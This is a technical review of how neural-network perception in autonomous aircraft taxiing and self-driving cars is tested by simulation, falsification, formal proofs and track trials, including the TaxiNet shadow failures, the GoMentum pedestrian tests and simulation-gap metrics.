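In more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs, TaxiNet satisfied this formula only 55% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs the aircraft left the runway. With so many runs, chance could shift the 55% by only a percentage point or two. The figure doesn't estimate how TaxiNet would perform in ordinary taxiing, because an aircraft rarely starts 8 metres off the centreline and pointing 30 degrees away from it. But the starting ranges did leave the aircraft enough time to recover, so the failures still needed explaining.

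### Early mornings, an intersection and the aircraft's own shadow

The researchers plotted the robustness value ρ against each of the six features and looked for patterns. With so few features, they didn't need VerifAI's automatic analysis of the error table.

Almost all late-morning runs satisfied the formula, while TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It performed about equally well along most of the runway, but for starting points between 1,350 and 1,500 metres ρ dropped to about −30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and the crossing obscured the centreline and edge markings in the simulated images.

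The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day, so too much light could not explain why it did worse under a clear sky at 2 pm. The researchers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

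To test this explanation, they wrote a second Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day varied. They ran it with X-Plane's shadows on and then off. Performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. Since the two sets of runs differed in nothing else, this is strong evidence that shadows caused the fluctuations. Such evidence would be hard to get at a real airport.

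The researchers also checked whether the controller was at fault. They reran the failing cases with the simulator's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, as in the "perfect network" step of compositional falsification. The aircraft satisfied the formula every time, so the network's wrong estimates had caused all of these failures.

He, Yu and colleagues, a team from NASA and Boeing, also came across the shadow problem. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* describes their tool, SysAI, which fits a statistical model to past simulations and chooses new ones near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. They applied it to Boeing's centreline-tracking system, for which several networks existed. When success meant staying within 40 feet (about 12 metres) of the centreline throughout a run, the success rate was high from about 9 am to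 1 pm and then dropped sharply, which they attribute to the wing's shadow on the runway. The network was trained on pictures taken at 9 am, so it had presumably never encountered the shadow. They don't report a test with shadows switched off, so the evidence for the cause comes mainly from Berkeley, but their result makes it less likely that the weakness was peculiar to Berkeley's copy of the system.

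He and colleagues also tested camera faults, which the Berkeley feature space did not include. They covered part of each picture with a black square of 10 pixels to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square had little effect in most places, but near the horizon or the front wheel it made the aircraft stray much farther from the centreline. Wrong brightness and contrast settings could send the aircraft off the left side of the runway.

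### Retraining TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues next trained three new versions, using as many pictures as for the original.

| Version | Training pictures | Satisfied the formula | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's training settings | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | random scenes from the Scenic test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | the same ranges, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
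| Specialised | more scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Using more varied pictures brought most of the improvement and made performance consistent across times of day and cloud types. The one-point difference between the generic and Halton versions could be chance, but the drop from 3.9% to 0.6% of runs leaving the runway is too large to be chance, at least for these two networks. The study reports only one network for each training method, so retraining might give a different gap. The training pictures also came from the same program as the tests, or a variant of it, so the gains may not carry over to other conditions.

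The generic and Halton versions still failed at the intersection. For the specialised version, the researchers raised the share of training scenes between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway at the intersection, although it typically still strayed several metres from the centreline. Elsewhere the specialised version did worse than the other two, which is unsurprising because the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres now supplied only 10% of the scenes instead of 40%. The researchers suggest that further improvement might require a larger training set.

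The researchers had identified the intersection by looking at a plot, but VerifAI could also find it automatically. Starting from the original Scenic program, they ran the cross-entropy sampler on the generic version for about 1,200 simulations. The sampler came to favour the places where the generic version did worst. By the end, it drew about 79% of starting points from between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, up from 10% at first. Another 16% came from between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% from the first 200 metres.

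The researchers tested whether scenes chosen this way make ideal training data by training the generic version further, with 20% more pictures of one of three kinds.

| Added pictures | Runs that satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 85% |
| Scenes from the cross-entropy search | 82% |
| Scenes near the intersection | 73% |

Random pictures helped most, and pictures of the intersection made the network worse, possibly because the markings are obscured there and the network had to learn to estimate position from pictures that contain little information about it. None of these versions did better than training from scratch on a larger set. A car detector in the group's earlier work had improved when trained on its failures, so whether such training helps seems to depend on the network and the kind of failure.

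The best version still failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system". They planned to repeat the cycle of testing and retraining, enlarge the training set and try a more complex network.

### Three tests of one small network

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), at Stanford, trained their own network for the same task and made it small enough for a verifier to analyse. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, the network steers a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second at Grant County International Airport. Before a picture reaches the network, a program crops it, turns it grey and divides it into 128 boxes. The program then averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box and shifts all the values so that their mean is 0.5. The network therefore receives 8 by 16 numbers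 instead of a colour picture of 200 by 360 pixels, and needs only 32 neurons in its hidden layers.

The first test was ordinary simulation, with 400 random runs between 9 am and 3 pm under four kinds of cloud. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off its heading. After 20 seconds it was never more than about a metre from the centreline. These starting conditions were easier than Berkeley's and left out the early morning, but how the pictures were prepared may also have helped. Fixing the mean brightness reduces the effect of dim light, and keeping only the brightest pixels in each box should make shadows matter less.

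For the second test, Julian and colleagues searched for small disturbances of the pictures that would drive the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. They set a limit δ on how much each of the 128 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change. At each step, a search algorithm chose which way to turn the rudder, and a network verifier called Marabou computed the disturbance within the limit that would turn it farthest that way. The search algorithm therefore had to choose only a direction and a strength, instead of 128 separate values.

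| Limit δ | Result of the simplest search |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | no failure found |
| 0.027 | no failure found |
| 0.028 | off the taxiway after 26 steps |
| 0.035 | off the taxiway after 21 steps |
| 0.040 | off the taxiway after 11 steps |

With disturbances limited to 0.040, always pushing left was enough. At 0.035, the search had to turn the aircraft right first and then sharply left. When the researchers replaced Marabou with 5,000 random disturbances per picture, still at 0.035, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline.

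The network was easiest to mislead where the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. The same attack, started from other points along the taxiway, succeeded only when the aircraft crossed in a gap. The method combines the two approaches by using a tool built for proofs to supply the steps of a falsification search. Its disturbances are pixel noise, which may never occur on a real taxiway.

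The third test was a proof. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, wanted to show that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre. They needed a description of all the pictures the network might receive, and obtained it by training a second network, the generator, on 10,000 pictures. The proof then works as follows:

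1. The generator draws a runway picture for any position and heading. Two extra inputs control other variation, such as which part of a centreline dash is visible.
2. The researchers join the generator to the steering network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
3. They divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
4. For each cell, a verifier computes the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce.
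5. From these limits and two equations for the aircraft's motion, they compute every cell the aircraft could occupy one step later.
6. They repeat this to find the cells from which the aircraft can never leave the runway.

The verifier has to allow for errors in the network's estimates, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres right of the centreline, points 1 degree further right and moves in steps of one second. The steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated distance minus 0.44 times the estimated heading. With perfect estimates it is −1.9 degrees, which turns the aircraft to a heading of about −0.9 degrees. If the network's estimates can be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 metres and between 0 and 2 degrees, the steering angle can range from −1.1 to −2.7 degrees and the new heading from −0.1 to −1.7 degrees. A cell covers less than half a degree, so the verifier has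 to follow several cells from this one point.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof was inconclusive for some cells near the edge, and in most of these the aircraft is pointing off the runway and probably has no time to turn.

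The proof covers every starting point in the safe cells and allows for the network's worst possible error at every step, so it holds even if the errors persist. But it applies only to pictures that the generator can draw, and the training pictures came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work. They checked that the generator could come close to each training picture, and in the worst case the edge line was at a slightly wrong angle, but this check did not cover conditions missing from those pictures.

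The proof does not contradict the failures from the second test, although both concern the same small network, because the disturbed pictures contain noise that the generator doesn't produce. Katz and colleagues mention combining noise with the generator's variation as a next step. Julian and colleagues found no failure at 0.027, but *GUARDIAN* (2026) shows an aircraft leaving the runway under disturbances of at most 0.021 in a similar problem with 8 by 16 pictures. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that the earlier search missed something.

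*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes two simplifications that made the proof possible. The proof used a tiny grey picture, and it replaced the original generator with a simpler network that imitates it and is easier to verify. This small system has since become a standard test problem. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set in the 2026 verification competition that uses the combined network and tests whether its output stays close to a simple linear formula. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* also uses the small network for its taxiing example, so in 2026 researchers were still developing closed-loop proofs on a much simpler network than Boeing's.

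### Boeing's network as a table of probabilities

Boeing's larger network has 24 layers and takes colour pictures of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed a closed loop containing this network without looking inside it. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each kind of error, estimated from 11,108 pictures that Boeing supplied.

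Păsăreanu and colleagues divided positions into five ranges and headings into three (straight, left and right). Of the 1,972 pictures in which the aircraft pointed right, the network classified 1,017 correctly, 744 as straight and 211 as left. In the model, an aircraft pointing right therefore has a 51.6% chance of a correct heading estimate at each step. They combined such probabilities with a simple controller and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. They then used a program called PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft would ever be more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

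The published model is small enough to follow by hand for two steps. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. There is a 27% chance that wrong estimates make the controller turn right, which puts the aircraft to the right of the centreline and pointing right. From there, the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The chance of both turns is about 1%. PRISM did the same calculation for every possible sequence over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

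The example also shows how coarse the model is, since two wrong turns in a row are enough for a failure. The results depend on the choice of ranges as well as on the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to allow for the limited number of pictures by computing confidence intervals, but in two hours the computation got no further than four steps.

A more serious problem is that the model draws each error independently of the previous one, although poor light or a shadow can last for a whole run. The same assumption affects a safeguard against large errors. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, in *Case Study*, had earlier analysed Boeing's taxiing networks in isolation, looking for patterns of neuron activity that go with large errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues used such patterns to reject about 18% of pictures as suspicious. After each rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts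 after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, ten in a row would happen about three times in 100 million, but the real rate is probably much higher because successive pictures are so similar.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Christopher Watson, Rajeev Alur and colleagues split Boeing's pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that it started centred and straight.

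| Light | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses the earlier method, which mixes all the pictures. Its figure of 30.7% is far too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one. This difference fits Berkeley's finding that TaxiNet failed in dim light. But someone had to know that light mattered before splitting the pictures, and the method would have missed a problem with shadows unless someone had also split the pictures by whether they contained shadows.

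### Proofs about single inputs

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues at Imperial College London and Boeing applied a network verifier called Venus to two other Boeing networks from the same DARPA programme, neither of which steers a taxiing aircraft. Their paper, *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, checks local robustness, with ε as the largest change allowed to any input value.

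The first network classifies obstacles in colour pictures of 255 by 255 pixels as vehicles, people or something new. It has about 100,000 neurons, and the researchers had to improve Venus to handle a network that large. They picked 20 pictures that the network classified correctly and allowed two hours for each.

| Largest change per pixel value (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Ran out of time |
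|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The successful proofs cover only very small changes to a picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring shades in an ordinary digital picture are about 0.004 apart. A change of 0.0001 or 0.001 is too small to turn any pixel into the next shade, so the proofs cover no other picture that an ordinary digital camera could store. The study also doesn't connect the answers to what the aircraft would do next.

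The second network predicts whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. It has only eight inputs, covering the positions, headings and speeds of the two, and Venus took less than a second on each question. In 50 situations without a collision, the network still predicted no collision under every change the researchers tried. In 50 situations that ended in a collision, some changes made the network miss the collision in two cases at the smallest ε and in five at the largest. Some of these misses may not be errors, because a large enough change in the vehicle's speed or position can prevent the collision.

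Boeing and Imperial College continued this work in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023), which is about networks that estimate an aircraft's position and orientation during landing.

### Comparing simulation and proof

| Study | Network | Requirement | Inputs covered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | TaxiNet, trained again at Berkeley | within 1.5 m after 10 s | 4,000 random runs in varied light and weather | X-Plane's pictures and physics are realistic |
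| He and colleagues | Boeing's taxiing networks | within a set distance, such as 12 m | time of day, brightness, contrast, dirt | the fitted model is right between tests |
| Julian and colleagues | Stanford's small network | within 10 m | pixel noise up to a chosen limit | such noise can occur |
| Katz and colleagues | Stanford's small network | on the runway, then near its centre | every picture the generator can draw | the generator covers the real pictures |
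| Păsăreanu and colleagues | Boeing's 24-layer network | within 8 m and 35° | 11,108 pictures | the pictures are representative and errors are independent |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | two other Boeing networks | same answer for nearby inputs | surroundings of 20 pictures and 100 landing situations | robustness near these examples matters for safety |

VerifAI and a network verifier were never used on the same taxiing network, so the results do not show which method works better. The requirements also differ. An aircraft that settles 5 metres from the centreline fails Boeing's requirement but meets the limits of 8, 10 and 12 metres. Berkeley's 55% and Stanford's proof therefore do not show that the small network is safer than TaxiNet.

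The work on Stanford's small network comes closest to a direct comparison. The network passed 400 ordinary simulations, but a search aided by a verifier then made it fail. A proof showed that it could not fail on any picture from the generator. All three results can be correct because each covers different pictures.

None of the proofs would have revealed the shadow problem. Katz and colleagues could have added afternoon pictures to the generator's training data, but only if they had thought of it. The proof might then have failed for some cells, and the engineer would not have known whether the aircraft could really leave the runway from them or whether the verifier's estimates were too cautious. The obvious way to find out would be to run simulations from those cells. Proving local robustness would not have helped either, because a shadow changes many pixels by far more than Venus could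 handle. Fremont and colleagues found the problem because their features included time of day and clouds and they could look at the pictures from failed runs, so they did not need to suspect shadows in advance.

Even if all 4,000 of VerifAI's runs had passed, TaxiNet might have failed from a starting point between two of the tested ones. Katz and colleagues ruled out this possibility for the small network, within their model. They could do this because the network had few neurons and the model described the aircraft's motion with two equations, whereas Fremont and colleagues could test a much larger network with X-Plane's full physics.

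Most of this evidence, including the proof, depends on X-Plane, because the generator was trained on X-Plane's images. Julian and colleagues suggested checking the simulator's accuracy with a real aircraft on a taxiway.

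## From simulation to a test track with a real car

A simulated failure is useful to an engineer only if the real vehicle would fail in a similar way. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this with a self-driving car. The Berkeley researchers worked with the motoring club AAA and with LG Electronics, which made the LGSVL driving simulator. They searched for dangerous situations in the simulator, then staged seven of the simulated cases at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, with its own streets and junctions.

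### The hesitating pedestrian

The team first made a digital copy of part of the site. They drove around the area collecting laser scans, photographs and position data. They turned the scans into a three-dimensional model that included every bump and crack in the road, and covered it with textures from tens of thousands of photographs. They then marked the lanes, crossings and traffic signs. The real car and the simulated one used the same detailed maps.

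In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses its path, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program fixed both starting positions and the walking speed of 1 metre per second. It varied three parameters:

- the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian setting off, from 7 to 15 seconds
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping, from about 4 to 7 metres
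- the length of the pause

The researchers wanted to start the pedestrian moving when the car came within a set distance. The track's pedestrian was a dummy on a motor-driven platform that could not react to distance, so they used a delay instead, and a person released the dummy when a countdown ended.

The specification was

G(dist > 2.5 m)

where "dist" is the distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre and its side is 0.95 metres from it. The rule therefore leaves 40 centimetres in front of the car but more than 1.5 metres beside it, less half the pedestrian's width.

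VerifAI drew 1,294 tests at random from the program, and about 2% of them violated the rule. Most of these failures formed one cluster, in which the pedestrian set off fairly early and stopped after a short walk. Others had long delays, which were harder to reproduce with the track equipment. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track: two unsafe cases (F1 and F2), three marginal cases that passed but had failing neighbours (M1 to M3), and two safe cases surrounded by other safe ones (S1 and S2). Seven tests picked at random would have had only a 13% chance of including at least one that failed in simulation.

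### Twenty-three runs on the track

The test car was a 2018 Lincoln MKZ with a laser scanner, cameras and a GPS receiver accurate to about 2 centimetres. It ran Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software and the newest one the car's computer supported. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs, at 10 to 15 minutes each. At that rate, driving all 1,294 tests would have taken more than 200 hours.

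The table gives the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, in metres.

| Case | In simulation | In each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
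| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of the cases that were unsafe in simulation violated the rule on the track. In the first run of F1, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still, and hit it. Fourteen of the 15 runs of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

These numbers are small, so the true failure rates are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 5 unsafe runs out of 8, it extends from 24% to 91%, so unsafe cases might fail on the track anywhere from about a quarter of the time to nearly always. For 1 unsafe run out of 15, it extends from 0.2% to 32%. Taken alone, the five clean runs of S1 and S2 would fit a failure rate of 50%.

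The simulation results did help predict what happened on the track. If the two were unrelated, there would be less than a 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among the eight runs of F1 and F2. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, although several repeated the same case, and both unsafe cases came from the same cluster in one scenario. The study supports using simulation to choose track tests, but it provides very little evidence about what share of simulated failures would occur in reality.

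The one unsafe run among the "safe" cases was the first run of M3, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. M3 had a better robustness value in simulation than S1, so the unsafe run could not have been predicted from that value alone. The researchers had classed M3 as marginal because nearby tests failed, and engineers who select track tests would benefit from checking nearby tests too.

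The results also depend on how the researchers measured danger. They measured distance between the centres of the car and the dummy. In the third run of F2, this distance fell to 1.58 metres, less than in the collision, yet the car did not hit the dummy. The dummy must have been beside the car, where a person can be closer to the car's centre without being hit than in front of it. The researchers also estimated the time to collision by dividing the distance by the relative speed. The minimum for the collision was 2.1 seconds, which makes it look less dangerous than six other runs, presumably because the car was creeping and the distance between the centres never reached zero. The researchers planned to measure from surface to surface in future.

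### Perception, prediction and planning

To find out why the car failed, Fremont and colleagues replayed the track recordings in Dreamview, a program that displays what Apollo detects, predicts and plans. They assigned one cause to each of the six unsafe runs:

- **Perception, one run.** Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This was the run that ended in the collision.
- **Prediction, one run.** Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so it treated moving forward as safe.
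- **Planning, four runs.** Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass first.

The researchers call these causes hypotheses. They did not check them by rerunning the failures with perfect perception, as the group had done for TaxiNet. If the causes are right, four or five of the six failures would have happened even with a detection network proven to work correctly, which is a reason to test the whole car.

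### Measuring the simulation gap

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can give false confidence by missing a failure that the real car has, or it can raise a false alarm, so that engineers spend time on a failure that only the simulator produces. The M3 run is an example of false confidence. The three safe runs of F1 and F2 look like false alarms, but other runs of the same two cases failed.

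In 17 of the 23 runs, the real car stayed farther from the pedestrian than the simulated one had. Some of the difference arose because a person released the dummy and could not reproduce the planned delay exactly. To remove this effect, the Berkeley researchers took the four runs with accurate GPS records, extracted the actual values of the three parameters from the track recordings, and simulated each run five times with those values.

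They compared the car's trajectories with two measures. The first is the Skorokhod distance, which Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, had proposed for comparing two versions of a system. For traces x and y it is the lowest value, over all retimings r, of

max( sup |r(t) − t|, sup d(x(r(t)), y(t)) )

A retiming stretches some parts of one trace's timeline and compresses others, but keeps events in order. The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest remaining difference in position. The distance is the larger of the two terms under the retiming that makes that larger term as small as possible.

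Suppose two cars each drive 50 metres at 5 m/s and stop at the same place, but one sets off a second later. Compared moment by moment, they are up to 5 metres apart. Shifting one trace by a full second removes the gap but counts as a distance of 1. A shift of 0.83 seconds leaves a gap of 0.83 metres and gives the smallest distance, so the Skorokhod distance is 0.83.

The second measure, dynamic time warping, also matches the traces in order, but it averages the differences over the whole trajectory. If two trajectories differ by 1 metre at a single point out of many, the average is close to 0, but the Skorokhod distance is 1.

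| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 (collision) | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

On average, the simulated car was about a metre from where the real one had been, but at the worst point the gap was 5 to 11, in metres or seconds. The simulator reproduced the collision run least accurately. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Apollo would not drive from the real car's exact starting position, so the researchers had to move it slightly. The published table lists a case S3 that does not exist, which is probably a misprint.

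The five repeated simulations also differed from one another, although LGSVL is deterministic. The variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The result of a single simulation is therefore uncertain, and Fremont and colleagues suggest favoring track tests whose repeated simulations agree.

### From a measured gap to a guarantee

Deshmukh and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the Skorokhod distance useful. If a trace satisfies a formula, any trace less than δ away satisfies a relaxed version of that formula. The relaxed version loosens each condition by the most that a change of δ could alter it. For example, "always more than 2.5 metres away" becomes "always more than 2.5 − δ metres away". A deadline loosens by 2δ, because both the start and the end of the interval may shift.

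If the recorded distance to the pedestrian had a gap of 5 between simulation and track, as the car's trajectory did in the best of the four runs, a simulation that satisfies the rule would guarantee only that the real distance stays above −2.5 metres, which is always true. "Within ten seconds" would become "within twenty seconds". To guarantee 2.5 metres on the track, the simulated car would have to stay at least 7.5 metres away, and it did not in any of the seven cases. With the gap from the collision run, it would have to stay more than 13 metres away.

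The researchers therefore concluded that the simulation could produce similar runs but was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car on its own. The same limit applies to any failure probability calculated in the simulator.

Smaller gaps in these four runs would not have been enough either, because a guarantee needs an upper limit on the gap for every run that the scenario allows. A few measurements give only a lower limit on the largest gap. Deshmukh and colleagues search for the input that makes two models differ most, much as a falsifier searches for the lowest ρ. They found that two models that differed only in how the computer solved their equations could diverge enough to violate a requirement on settling time. Such a search is practical when both systems are simulations, but on a track each comparison takes 10 to 15 minutes.

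Later research has concentrated on making simulators more realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving and found that 76% try to reduce it. Only 61 of the studies measure more than one of four kinds of difference: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes. Measuring several still does not show which difference changes a test result from pass to fail. The GoMentum study recorded both trajectories and safety outcomes, but four runs are too few to relate the two.

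### Searching recorded drives for a scenario

Companies have large collections of recorded driving, and some of it may resemble the situation where a simulated car failed. An engineer who finds those recordings can run the car's software on real sensor data without staging the situation. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) proposed using the Scenic program that describes the situation as the search query, in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*.

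Their method works on single scenes. It examines only the pictures' labels, which list the type, position and heading of each object. A scene matches if the program has a probability (or probability density) above zero of generating it. The recording may contain extra objects, but each object in the program must correspond to a different object in the recording. The method translates the program into formulas for an SMT solver and checks one feature at a time. For a car "4 to 10 metres ahead" of another, it first checks that the rear car is on a road, then fixes that position and checks the car in front.

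The researchers tried five scenarios on 700 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and asked three people to search the same pictures. The method returned 69 matches, including all 49 on which the three people agreed. Of the other 20, the people had overlooked 12, and 8 were wrong because of faulty labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in a junction who was on the pavement in the picture. The method was more accurate than the people and saved labour, but it was not faster. It took between 7 and 40 minutes per scenario, or at least 68 minutes for all five, while a person needed about an hour.

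A cut-in or a hesitating pedestrian unfolds over time, so single scenes are not enough. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, extended the search to recordings. At each step j, the labels give the state of the scene, iⱼ, and what each object is doing, oⱼ, such as following a lane, changing lanes or standing still. A stretch of m steps matches if

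i₀ ∈ supp(Init), and oⱼ ∈ b(i₀, …, iⱼ) for every step j

The first condition is that the program could have generated the opening scene. In the second, b is the set of behaviours the program allows, given everything observed so far. Both conditions depend only on whether the scene or behaviour is possible, not on how likely it is.

The algorithm works in five steps:

1. It translates each behaviour in the program into a state machine. Each basic state is an activity, such as following a lane, and each transition has a condition.
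2. It assigns recorded objects of the right type to the objects in the program.
3. It takes a stretch of m steps and checks the opening scene with the 2021 method.
4. It moves through the stretch, keeping track of every state that each machine could be in, and removes the states that disagree with the recording. If a machine has no states left, the stretch does not match.
5. If the stretch fails, it tries the next one, and after the last stretch it tries another assignment of objects.

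In the researchers' example, a car follows its lane and changes lanes when a stationary car ahead is closer than a random threshold between 1 and 15 metres. The recording contains two cars. The algorithm first assigns the stationary car to the role of the moving one, which fails at once because the program never lets that car stand still. The other assignment works:

| Step | Distance (m) | Program allows | Recorded |
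|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | follow lane | follow lane |
| 1 | 14 | follow or change lane | follow lane |
| 2 | 10 | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 3 | 6.0 | follow or change lane | change lane |
| 4 | 1.4 | follow or change lane | follow lane |

By this definition, a recording in which the car never changes lanes can also match, because the program allows lane following at every step. To check a failure that happens during a lane change, an engineer needs a stricter program. The method also supports only part of Scenic. Behaviours cannot store values in variables, so the method cannot handle a program that picks a driver's braking distance at random once and keeps it for the whole run.

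Kim and colleagues tested the 2025 method on four scenarios with five nuScenes videos each. It was correct on 16 of the 20 videos, compared with 12 for the language model GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. It took 0.06 seconds on average, while the language models took 41 and 6 seconds. With only 20 videos, the lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. Both language models date from 2024, and their task was different because they had to identify the objects from the pictures, while the algorithm received labels. The algorithm's mistakes came from those labels. Another neural network had classified what each car was doing, and in one video its label switched between a left turn and a right turn while the car was turning left.

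Search time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the recording but exponentially with the number of objects. Eight objects can require up to 40,320 assignments, and that search exceeded its 10-second limit.

Neither study ran a driving system on the recordings it found, so the method has not yet confirmed or refuted a simulated failure. It suits tests of perception and prediction better than tests of complete driving, because a recording doesn't change when the software under test decides to brake. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence that the inputs that cause failures in tests on fixed recordings can differ from those that cause failures in closed-loop tests. For the GoMentum car, recordings of hesitating pedestrians could show whether Apollo often stops detecting them, but not whether its indecision would end in a collision. A search that finds no matching recordings can also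 be useful, because engineers can use it to decide which situations to record next.

### A standard for trustworthy simulation

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer submits simulated tests as evidence. AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the framework requires credible testing by simulation, on tracks and on real roads. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global regulation, which would require manufacturers to combine all three in a documented safety case.

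A new document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), ISO/PAS 34506, describes how to judge the simulator. According to ISO (2026), it sets criteria and procedures for qualifying virtual test environments, for both closed-loop tests and open-loop tests, where the system's actions do not affect what it senses next. ISO published it on 7 October 2026 and announced it on 5 November. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard.

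Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification:

- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which its makers developed it
- the way testers use it

Evidence like the GoMentum comparison would bear on the first level. The third level matters because a simulator may be accurate enough for one test and not for another. In *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, their earlier research for Transport Canada, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues likewise based their approach on the test's purpose and the vehicle's intended operating conditions, and they validated the approach with physical track tests.

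The specification does not cover validating individual models, such as those of a camera or the car's physics, or assessing the driving system itself. A qualified simulator can therefore still be used to run a poor set of scenarios. According to Highways News, the specification can support an application for approval under the new UN rules but does not replace their requirements. Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the specification, wants future versions to cover the latest simulation methods.

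## What industry did with the tools

There appears to be no public account of a manufacturer using Scenic and VerifAI to prepare a safety case under the proposed UN rules, though any manufacturer could do so without asking anyone, because both are free to download. Companies have helped fund the research and worked with the developers on two published studies, but neither amounts to adopting the tools.

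| Involvement | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Funding | Toyota, through a Berkeley research centre; the members of Berkeley DeepDrive; a graphics card from NVIDIA |
| Joint studies with the developers | Boeing; AAA and LG |
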